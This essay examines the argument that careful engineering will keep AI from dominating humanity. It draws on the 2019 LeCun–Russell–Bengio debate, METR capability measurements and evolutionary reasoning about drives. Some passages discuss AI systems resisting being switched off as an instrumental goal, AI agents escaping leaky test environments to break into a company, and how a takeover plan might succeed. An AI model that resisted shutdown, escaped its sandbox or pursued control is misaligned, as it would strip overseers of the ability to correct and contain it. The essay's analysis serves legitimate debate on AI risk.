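# Would careful design keep machines from dominating us?

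## The argument and the terms it uses

According to the argument from careful design, machines are unlikely to dominate humanity because someone would have to build in the features that would make them dangerous, and competent builders will leave those features out or constrain them. Machine domination is a lasting state in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems, not people, decide what happens to humanity and people cannot reverse it. The worry is old. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that Alan Turing cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) when he wrote about people losing control of machines.

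### Where the argument comes from

The argument's best-known statement is *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a short opinion piece from September 2019. The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, published it on Scientific American's blog network. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate, which some animals evolved through natural selection but machines never had to.

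LeCun posted a link to the article on Facebook, and at the end of September a debate broke out in the comments. Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio* introduces the two main respondents. Stuart Russell is a Berkeley professor who co-wrote one of the most widely used AI textbooks. Yoshua Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and led its institute for learning algorithms. Zador, the computer scientist Francesca Rossi and several others also joined in. The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019) covered the dispute on 10 October. Ben Pace copied the thread to the AI Alignment Forum, a site for safety researchers, as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

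Russell objected that almost any task gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it has no built-in wish for power. LeCun answered that only very foolish people would build such a machine without safeguards, and he listed several. Rossi thought it would be odd to build a machine without aligning it with human values, though she called that alignment a research challenge. Bengio, who tried to summarise both sides fairly, concluded that the answer depended on whether people can close the gap between what machines pursue and what people want. He wasn't sure they could, but he thought it reasonable to expect that they eventually would.

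Much of the rest of the argument comes from two other writers. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, argued more broadly against predictions of technological doom in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, also from 2019. Jeff Hawkins, chief scientist at the research company Numenta, wrote a chapter of *A Thousand Brains* (2021) on the existential risks of machine intelligence, meaning risks to humanity's survival, and later defended his doubts about them in podcast interviews.

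### What domination is, and what it isn't

An outcome counts as machine domination only if machines make the decisions and people cannot take back control. Software that mismanages a power grid for a week doesn't qualify, because engineers can take the grid back. A dictatorship that uses AI to make itself permanent may be irreversible, but it doesn't qualify either, because people, however few, still make the decisions.

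Official documents more often use the term "loss of control", which is broader than domination. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, applies it to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Only the impossible cases could amount to domination, and the same paper adds that even those would not always end in extinction. The European Union's Code of Practice, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines the risk more broadly as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", even temporarily. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that enough disruption could make people lose control without any machine gaining it. Domination therefore always involves loss of control,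 but many losses of control would fall short of domination, so evidence about one is only partial evidence about the other.

Accidents, misuse and job loss are also different from domination. When a medical system gives a wrong diagnosis, someone gets hurt, but people can still withdraw the system. When a government or a criminal uses AI as a weapon, a person is giving the orders. Owners, voters and legislators still set the rules when software replaces clerks. Zador and LeCun name all of these dangers and consider them more pressing than an accidental takeover. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the 2026 report treats effects on the labour market as systemic risks and discusses loss of control separately. But heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* also lists threats to human autonomy among those systemic risks, so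 the categories are not sharply separated. Misuse could also lead to domination. Bengio asked in the exchange how anyone could guarantee that no single person, out of stupidity or greed, would release a dangerous system.

### The vocabulary

One example from the Facebook thread covers most of the terms. Elliot Olds, whose comment opened the debate, asked readers to imagine an AI with the goal of making as much money as possible on the stock market.

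The money is this trading system's objective, the quantity that developers train or program a system to make as large or as small as possible. Developers can train it by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries trades, a scoring rule rates the results, and the training procedure adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the finished program chooses its own trades for weeks with little human direction, it is an agent, a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal.

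A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps to reach something else. If money is the trading agent's final goal, a faster data feed is an instrumental one. Olds argued that staying switched on is another, because a program that has stopped running earns nothing. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that the same instrumental goals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources, are useful for very different final goals. A system pursues something if it picks actions that tend to bring that thing about and adapts them when circumstances change. None of these terms imply that the system has feelings.

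A system's objective can differ from its final goal, though the two are easily confused. Developers choose the objective, but what the trained system pursues, if anything, depends on how training shaped it. LeCun relied on a version of this point when he told Russell that developers trained the AI systems of 2019 on an objective in advance, and that the systems then worked without regard to it.

Misalignment is a gap between what a system pursues and what its builders or users want. The trading firm wants to make a profit, but also to obey the law and avoid crashing the market, and an objective that counts only money omits those other goals. The specification problem is the difficulty of writing an objective that includes everything that matters. Misalignment can also arise when the objective is fine but training produces a system that pursues something else.

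A safeguard is anything that people add to a system or its surroundings to prevent harm. For the trading agent it might be a penalty in the objective for illegal trades, an isolated test market with play money, or an off-switch. An off-switch works only if the system lets people use it. Corrigibility is a system's readiness to let people correct it, retrain it or switch it off.

### The five premises

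With these terms the argument can stand in order:

1. Present AI is far too limited to dominate anyone, and the fear reads too much into it.
2. Intelligence does not itself bring a drive to dominate.
3. A machine would be dangerous only if it had certain features that someone must build in.
4. Competent builders will leave these features out or constrain them.
5. People will find and repair the remaining faults before they become irreversible.

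The conclusion is that machine domination is unlikely.

This argument is a reconstruction, and no one author states all of it together. LeCun comes closest, but his version is spread across an article he co-wrote and several Facebook comments. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) sorted about three dozen objections to worrying about AI into six groups. He lists objections similar to these premises as separate entries: that no obvious path leads from current AI to general intelligence, that drives for control have to be programmed in, and that people can reprogram a machine they don't like. Yampolskiy opposes the sceptics and likens them to people who deny climate change, so his catalogue is more useful as a record of their claims than as a test of them.

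Pinker states premise 1 most plainly. He judged the AI systems of 2019 to be "nowhere near achieving general intelligence", and added that none had made a move towards taking over the lab. LeCun, describing the AI of the same year, wrote that nobody had a good design for an autonomous machine that could devise new strategies in the real world.

All the defenders accept premise 2. Pinker describes it as the difference between being smart and wanting something. Hawkins said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Jeff Hawkins*, 2021) that people who worry imagine a machine with human or animal drives because they can't separate intelligence from the brain's other functions.

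Premise 3 comes from LeCun, who states flatly in Pace's transcript that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". Hawkins names self-replication as a particular feature to avoid and regards intelligence without it as safe in this respect.

Writers express Premise 4 in different tones. Pinker advises against building an all-powerful, tamperproof Doomsday Computer. *Nothing to worry about in AGI* quotes Hawkins, who told the podcaster Sam Harris that people could put bad things into computers just as they could make bad cars, and then said, "But we don't do that."

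Premise 5 rests mostly on the ordinary history of engineering. Pinker says that people develop technology step by step, test it before use and keep adjusting it. LeCun gave the example of Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks once the side effects showed. Neither of them establishes the final clause, that repair will come before a fault is irreversible. The argument needs this clause because domination is irreversible by definition. LeCun recognised this near the end of the exchange, when he guessed that the real disagreement was over whether builders might inadvertently produce a powerful system with a bad objective that nobody could change.

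### What follows if a premise fails

Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, has said of AI doomsday scenarios that they need a long chain of if-then conditions, and that one break anywhere in the chain averts disaster. Yampolskiy quotes the remark as an example of professional scepticism, but it is a fair description of how the five premises work together. Domination requires that someone build a machine capable of it (C), that the machine have dangerous features (F), that the builders' constraints be missing or fail (U), and that nobody repair the fault in time (I). The probability is then

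P(domination) = P(C) × P(F given C) × P(U given C and F) × P(I given C, F and U).

Premise 1 is that the first factor is tiny at present. Premises 2 and 3 are reasons to think the second is small, premise 4 bears on the second and third, and premise 5 bears on the last. If each factor were one in ten, to take an illustrative figure, the product would be one in ten thousand. But each later factor is a probability given that the earlier steps have already gone wrong, and the same capability that makes a machine dangerous may also make it harder to constrain and repair. Bengio said something close to this in the exchange, arguing that smarter agents find it easier to exploit a flaw in their objective, that the flaw does more harm, and that people have less time to react. Shermer's argument is less reassuring if the steps are linked in this way. With the last two factors at nine in ten, for example,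 the product rises to about one in 120.

If premise 1 is false or stops being true, the claim that no machine could dominate anyone today fails too. The other four premises are unaffected, because they concern machines that are capable enough to dominate people.

Premise 3 depends on premise 2. If intelligence did bring a drive to dominate, every sufficiently intelligent machine would have one without anybody building it in. Premise 3 would then be false, and the argument would depend entirely on constraint and repair. But premise 2 can be true while premise 3 is false, and this is Russell's position. He agrees that nobody needs to install a lust for power, but says that the danger comes from ordinary goals. Even a good defence of premise 2 therefore does not answer his objection.

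If dangerous features arise from training or from ordinary goals, without builders designing them in, then half of premise 4 fails, because builders can't prevent these features by leaving them out of the design. They can still constrain the features, but they have to find them first.

Premise 4 could also fail in other ways, such as through haste or malice, and the argument would then depend on premise 5 alone. Yampolskiy thinks deliberate design of a dangerous AI is the strongest case against the sceptics. Whether or not it is, Zador and LeCun did not set out to answer it, since they claimed that people are unlikely to end up under machine rule "unwittingly". If premise 5 fails, people may be unable to recover from the first serious fault that gets through, so premise 4 would have to hold almost without exception.

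None of these failures on its own shows that domination is likely. To show that, a critic has to show that several premises fail together and also give some reason to think that domination would follow.

### Unlikely, impossible, not worth preparing for

The five premises show at most that machines are unlikely to dominate us, because premises 4 and 5 are claims about how competent people usually behave, and such claims can't show that an outcome is impossible. Defenders of the argument sometimes go further. Zador and LeCun use the word "unlikely" in the middle of their article but end it by saying that even in the worst case the robots will remain under human command. Pinker calls the fear of subjugation "chimerical", and the scenarios in which a machine ruins the world by taking an instruction too literally "self-refuting".

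Whether to prepare depends on the stakes and the burden of precautions as well as the odds, so people who agree on the odds can still disagree about what to do. Bengio suspected that this explained much of the quarrel. He wrote that LeCun and Zador were perhaps satisfied with a 99.9% probability of fixing misalignment, while Russell would not accept the remaining one in a thousand when the loss was existential. Zador's complaint that killer robots are a distraction from more serious problems is also a claim about priorities, and it needs evidence that attention to one takes attention from the other. Some people say the danger is too far off to deserve work now, but Yampolskiy replies that safety methods may take even longer to develop than the machines. Bengio thought such machines were "not for tomorrow" but still held that it was not too early to start thinking about them.

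The argument from careful design also depends on preparation. LeCun compared a machine without safeguards to a car without brakes and asked why anyone would be so stupid as to leave the brakes out. But brakes are a precaution that someone had to work out how to make. Hawkins told Harris that he worries about the risks a lot, and he wants society to stay vigilant and never to create a self-replicating system. A defender of the argument can consistently claim that ordinary engineering will supply the precautions as the machines arrive, with no special effort ahead of time, but not that the danger is "not worth preparing for."

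## Whether the fear overestimates present AI

People who say that the fear of machine domination overestimates present AI may mean that no system running today could dominate anyone, that the methods behind today's systems will never lead to one that could, or that the fear comes from an inflated view of what today's systems can do. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. For instance, a list of mistakes by current models supports the first claim but is weak evidence of what their successors could do.

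### LeCun's case in 2026

LeCun, who had left Meta and founded AMI Labs in Paris, made versions of all three claims in 2026. Speaking to reporters in Seoul on 12 October, he rejected calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development. According to the Korean news article *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he called an AI takeover science fiction and said present AI is not smart enough to control humanity. He said that, except in mathematics and software development, present AI only reproduces knowledge people have already built up. He also argued that AI improves gradually and in many fields at once, so no superpowered machine could suddenly appear and rule over people.

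Earlier that month he told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about a recent run of incidents with rogue AI agents, including a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the company Hugging Face. He said that the agents did exactly what people had asked of them, and that their isolated test environments were "leaky and horribly designed" (Constantin 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He may be right, but this is a complaint about the builders, which bears on premises 4 and 5. It doesn't affect premise 1, since the agents were evidently capable enough to break in. He also called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded" and said that a kind of paranoia leads people inside the labs to bad decisions. Even if paranoia explains their fear, it doesn't show that they are wrong.

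At a conference in Paris in July, LeCun said that a four-year-old has learned more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are good with sequences of symbols and can pass exams, but LeCun thinks they will never reach real intelligence. His company is instead building "world models", which are supposed to understand physical surroundings and predict what will happen in them.

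Even if he is right about language models, a machine without a child's grasp of the physical world could still be dangerous through software, one of the two fields he exempts. He has also raised a reported $1 billion to build the machines he thinks will succeed where language models fail. A machine that understands the physical world and plans in it would be better equipped to dominate people than a chatbot is. His claim about language models therefore casts doubt on only one route to such machines.

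### Performance and competence

Sceptics have good reason to distrust impressive demonstrations, because a system can do a task well without the wider understanding we would expect of a person who did the same task. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks described this as the difference between performance and competence. His example was a program that labels a photograph as people playing Frisbee in a park. If a person said that, we would assume they knew roughly what shape a Frisbee is and whether you can eat one, but the image labellers of 2017 had no such knowledge.

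The example is dated, since today's chatbots can answer those questions easily, but people are still as tempted to make the mistake. A model that scores well on hard mathematics problems has shown that it can do problems like those. People have to check separately whether it also has the other abilities of a mathematician with the same score.

The same mistake can also make us underestimate a machine. We doubt that a person who bungles something simple can do anything hard, and that inference doesn't carry over to machines either. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's top model of November 2026, solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted.

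### What the scores measure

The most widely cited measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which METR predicts that an AI agent will succeed with a given reliability. METR gives agents over a hundred software tasks, records which ones they complete, and fits a curve to the results. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task that takes people time *t* is roughly

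p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β describes how quickly success drops off as tasks get longer. As Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains, METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve, and it is always much shorter. GPT-5, the best model of August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. That works out to a β of about 0.8. These times describe how hard the tasks are for people. They don't tell us how long the model itself runs.

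This measure began to reach its limit in 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of those it had guessed how long people would take. Timing people properly is expensive, since two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time. METR came to regard any value above 16 hours as unreliable.

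In November, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to the rest of the title, these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), citing The Information, says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

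Test scores can also make progress look more sudden than it is. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, points out that scores on a fixed benchmark normally follow an S-shaped curve, because most benchmarks contain problems of fairly similar difficulty. Once a model can solve some of these problems, it can soon solve most of them.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is a research problem from 1859, not a question written as a test, and concerns how prime numbers are spread along the number line. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

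Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge built on a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says that he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain needed to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he is not yet an expert in them.

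Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of the file, but people still have to check that this statement is the real Riemann hypothesis. A day later, two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library ran several independent proof checkers and certified that both the statement and the proof are correct, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. Alpöge had not released a version for human readers, because the machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Zvi's *AI #196*.

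The Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet awarded its $1 million prize for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the institute requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. The proof is very probably correct, though mathematicians have yet to absorb it.

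The proof shows that, in at least one field, a language model can help produce knowledge that no person had, though Alpöge still steered the work towards a promising approach. It doesn't refute LeCun, because he had exempted mathematics a month earlier.

### Where the systems fall short

METR's November update also included tasks that require judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

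Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a similar gap in November when it tested six models on work that its staff really do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which lead Epoch's Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks.

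OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the November update of a September report, gives the most detailed estimates of how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. Their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes people then have to correct.

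Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks that data of this kind should replace the benchmark charts. In September he read OpenAI's first release as showing no real progress on research tasks. His November essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the more careful claim that progress is much slower than forecasters expected. He calculates that AI systems reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to account for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

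Naam's 16 minutes and OpenAI's 46% on tasks of several hours can both be true, because success falls off slowly as tasks get longer. The length of task a model can complete is therefore measured in minutes at 80% reliability and in hours at 50%. Which figure matters depends on the use. A mathematician can accept nine failed attempts if Lean can verify that the tenth is correct, but someone who hands an agent a company's payroll can't accept repeated failures.

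A takeover would be more like the payroll, since it would take many steps, against people who notice failures and respond to them. If a plan has twenty steps and each works 80% of the time, the whole plan works about 1% of the time. The real odds could be higher, since a system might retry failed steps or run many copies of itself, or lower, since early failures would alert people. Together with the weak results on judgment, this makes it very likely that no system of 2026 could dominate anyone. But that is an inference, because none of these tests measures the ability to dominate, and outsiders can't test the unreleased models that companies use internally, some of which are stronger.

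### Whether present methods lead further

The sceptics' case about methods rests largely on the limits of reinforcement learning, which developers now use to train their models. It works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can in mathematics and much of programming. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, but these were concentrated in those two fields, and it warned that other kinds of work may not have seen the same speed-up. Nobody has an automatic way to check whether a research plan was wise. If good judgment can't be scored easily, this kind of training may never produce much of it.

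One reply is that AI research consists largely of programming and measurable experiments, so models that are good at those could help people find the methods that are still missing. The best evidence that this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR's staff access to internal data and employees. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though it called that figure very uncertain.

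Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of this on trust. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it doesn't show whether judgment improved too. METR warned that growth may have been unusually slow in the years it used for comparison. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the change, whereas METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use the models mainly as assistants. In informal polls, they guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR gave those guesses very little weight.

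OpenAI has also published a measurement that shows how misleading a plateau can be. It tracks how well its models predict unseen text after the first stage of training, before any reinforcement learning. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. The models improved a great deal over those years because OpenAI made its gains in later stages of training, but a sceptic who saw only this measurement could reasonably have concluded that they had stopped improving. Since GPT-5.3, the first stage has been improving again too. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the trend is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

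Some people in the industry hold the opposite view as confidently as LeCun holds his. According to the Free Press Journal, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence lab, wrote in November that the scientific problems of making AI more capable are "likely solved" and that what remains is "plumbing", experimentation and know-how in particular fields. Like LeCun, he has a company whose prospects depend on his being right. The evidence so far counts against a hard limit on AI in fields where computers can check the answers, but whether there is one for judgment is an open question.

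### Where the fear comes from

The classic arguments for fearing machines are much older than today's models, and they are about machines that their writers knew did not exist. If the fear came from overrating present machines, it should have started when machines became impressive.

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, started from a real program in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Arthur Samuel's draughts player, which had learned to beat its author. He didn't think a draughts program threatened anyone, but he worried about machines that would act too fast for people to interrupt, and he urged people to make sure that the purpose they put into such a machine was the one they wanted. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an openly hypothetical machine that far surpasses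 every person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that it could design still better machines, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced systems with goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers counteracted this.

All of these arguments concern what would follow if a machine had certain abilities, so showing that Samuel's program or GPT-6.2 Astra lacks those abilities does not refute them. To answer Omohundro, a critic has to show that a very capable system would not behave as he predicted, which is a dispute about premises 2 and 3.

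The charge of inflation fits some present-day forecasts better. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) calculates that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. That conclusion depends on what present systems can do. If the index overstates their progress on real work, as Naam would expect, the date is too early. Brooks's warning is therefore a good objection to many claims about when dangerous machines will arrive, but a much weaker objection to the claim that they would be dangerous.

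### Forecasts that have come due

The alarmed side has made some bad predictions. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also predicted faster progress than occurred on several measures. When GPT-5 came out that August, commenters on tdo's page pointed out that the best models scored about 75% on a benchmark of software repairs, while the scenario had predicted 85% by the end of the month. One of its curves also predicted an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, and a commenter correctly doubted that any model would come close to four hours that year.

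But it didn't take much longer. Naam gives an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. The scenario is now ahead of reality again on this measure, since by late 2026 its AIs can do tasks that take people months. But Zvi judges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's finding puts the real speed-up of AI research several months ahead of the scenario.

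Careful forecasters who take the danger seriously have recently underestimated AI progress. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at year's end was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March she thought this was much too conservative, and by November the reported figure was about a work week, although METR had changed its tasks by then. Zvi notes that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

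It is harder to judge how accurate the defenders of careful design have been. Pinker's judgment in 2019 that AI was nowhere near general intelligence described the AI of that year, and LeCun gave no date by which language models should stop improving. Naam's claim is easier to check. In September he interpreted the research tasks as showing no real progress, but two months later OpenAI's longer series showed that success had roughly doubled since March. The record is thin, but so far forecasts over a few months have tended to underestimate progress on tasks that computers can check, while the more dramatic long-range scenarios have overestimated what AI does in real work.

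### From today's weakness to tomorrow's safety

If present systems are too weak to dominate anyone, people have some time, and how much depends on how fast the systems improve. Naam found that benchmark extrapolations overstate real performance at OpenAI by a factor of 33, or about five doublings. If the length of real tasks that AI systems can complete doubled every 3.6 months, as it does on METR's benchmark, they would make up the difference in about a year and a half. If it doubled every seven months, they would need about three years.

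Naam thinks that growth in real work is slower than the benchmark suggests, at least at 80% reliability. At lower reliability, growth looks faster in OpenAI's own figures. Its agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could manage at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. These rates may not continue. But a defender of premise 1 who wants to make a claim about the machines of 2030 needs a reason to expect that progress will stop, and the mistakes machines make in 2026 don't provide one.

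LeCun answers that improvement will be gradual, so people will see trouble coming. But gradual improvement in a system's parts can still produce a sudden change in what the whole system can do. At 80% reliability per step, the twenty-step plan succeeds about 1% of the time. At 95% it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. Someone who tracked only the reliability of single steps could miss how much the plan's chances had improved. People could watch for this by testing whole plans, but those are the long tasks that METR finds slowest and most expensive to measure.

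## Whether intelligence brings a drive to dominate

People want food, safety and status because ancestors who wanted them left more descendants. Defenders of premise 2 think this history explains the human drive to dominate, and that intelligence only makes us better at acting on it. On their view, a machine without such a history would have no drive to dominate, however intelligent it became.

### How Zador and LeCun reason

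In Scientific American, Zador and LeCun define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. By this definition, intelligence is a means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. In animals, it came from natural selection, which left even the simplest organisms with instincts to survive and reproduce. Intelligence was one more aid to survival. Zador and LeCun think that intelligence, like horns, can help an animal fight for rank but doesn't make it want to.

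AI systems never went through natural selection, so they never needed a survival instinct, and people can direct the systems' intelligence toward any goal. According to the article, we expect intelligence and dominance to go together in machines because they did in our own history. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence helped individuals gain rank, and rank helped them reproduce.

Zador and LeCun argue that machines won't have a survival instinct because they never needed one. This inference is the weak point of their argument. They show that the usual cause of the instinct is missing in machines, but their conclusion follows only if nothing else can cause it. Critics have suggested several other causes. AI systems might compete with one another or pick up motives from people, or their builders might give them the wrong motives by mistake.

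### What elephants and orangutans can show

Zador and LeCun ask what we would believe about intelligence if we had evolved from elephants or orangutans. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest mate. Orangutans mostly live alone. The females don't seek dominance, though the males occasionally fight over access to them. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence, and that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

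The comparison between male and female elephants is the most useful part. The sexes presumably don't differ much in intelligence, yet only the males regularly fight for rank, so intelligence alone can't be the cause. The females also have a survival instinct, as all animals do, and it hasn't made them domineering. That counts against the article's own subtitle, in which the survival instinct leads to the impulse to dominate.

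In the Facebook exchange, LeCun used orangutans to support a stronger claim, that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired ones. He asked how else anyone could explain why orangutans don't dominate. Alex Turner, who was trying to prove instrumental convergence mathematically at the time, later reviewed the exchange and thought LeCun had claimed too much. Turner accepted that orangutans are some evidence against power-seeking being common among minds. But there are other explanations of their behaviour. A mind that doesn't seek power at an orangutan's level of ability might do so at a higher one, or the orangutan's way of thinking might be hard to reproduce in a machine.

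Turner also restated LeCun's point in a form he considered much better: some animals seek power and others don't, so it must be possible to design an agent with some intelligence that doesn't seek power. Since builders will be trying to do that, why should we expect their machines to turn out more like humans than like orangutans? He added that even this version is imprecise, because it places all minds on one line between humans and orangutans, and nobody can say where on that line a personal computer belongs.

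His question is a fair challenge to anyone who assumes that machines will resemble us. But the answer depends on how well builders succeed at what they are trying to do, so we can't find it by looking at animals.

The animals also compete for rank within their own species, as elephants do with other elephants, while machine domination would be control over a different kind of creature. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* that people and their livestock make up more than 96% of the mass of all mammals, and that the fate of many wild species depends on human decisions. People reached this position because they wanted land, food and timber and were better than other animals at getting them, not because they competed with gorillas for rank.

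### Pinker on projection

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) argues that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He traces history's despots and serial killers to testosterone-sensitive brain circuits that natural selection shaped in one species of primate. He finds it telling that so few prophets of doom imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to kill innocent people or dominate civilisation.

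In his 2019 chapter, Pinker argues that the fear of machines dominating us confuses intelligence with motivation. He says people who hold this fear picture intelligence as an all-powerful potion that humans have more of than animals. They reason that humans used it to domesticate or exterminate animals, and technologically advanced societies enslaved less advanced ones, so a machine with even more of it would do the same to us. For Pinker, knowing and inferring are computation, whereas having a purpose is a matter of control, in which a system compares the current state of the world with a goal state and acts to reduce the difference. A thermostat has a crude purpose in this sense but hardly any knowledge, while an encyclopedia has plenty of knowledge but no purpose.

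This is a good reply to anyone who argues from what humans did to what machines will do, but it doesn't answer people who reach the same conclusion in another way. Russell's example in the Facebook exchange was a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, and he explicitly excluded hatred, emotion and any desire for power. Projection can also reassure people without good reason, since someone who expects a machine to behave like a female elephant is generalizing from animals just as much as someone who expects it to behave like an alpha male.

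### Hawkins's old and new brain

Hawkins ties the distinction between intelligence and motivation to brain anatomy. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he defined intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world. In people, the neocortex, the wrinkled outer sheet of the brain, does this. His theory divides the neocortex into about 150,000 columns that each learn their own models, then vote on what the person is looking at or touching.

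Older parts of the brain supply the motives. In *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins imagines a conversation in which a hungry old brain asks for food. The neocortex calmly answers that it knows two places to find some, one along a river and one across a field where tigers live. The old brain reacts to the tigers and rejects the second option. A machine copy of the neocortex alone would be more like a map, which people can use to plan a rescue or a robbery but which has no goals of its own.

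Many neuroscientists dislike this division. Birds and reptiles have a structure closely related to the neocortex, and supposedly old parts of the human brain, such as the thalamus and the cerebellum, expanded along with the neocortex and have their own roles in thought. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks a more careful version of the idea holds up. In his version, a large group of brain regions start out with no knowledge and learn throughout life, while others, such as the brainstem, steer this learning with inborn signals. Here too, the part that learns has no goals to begin with.

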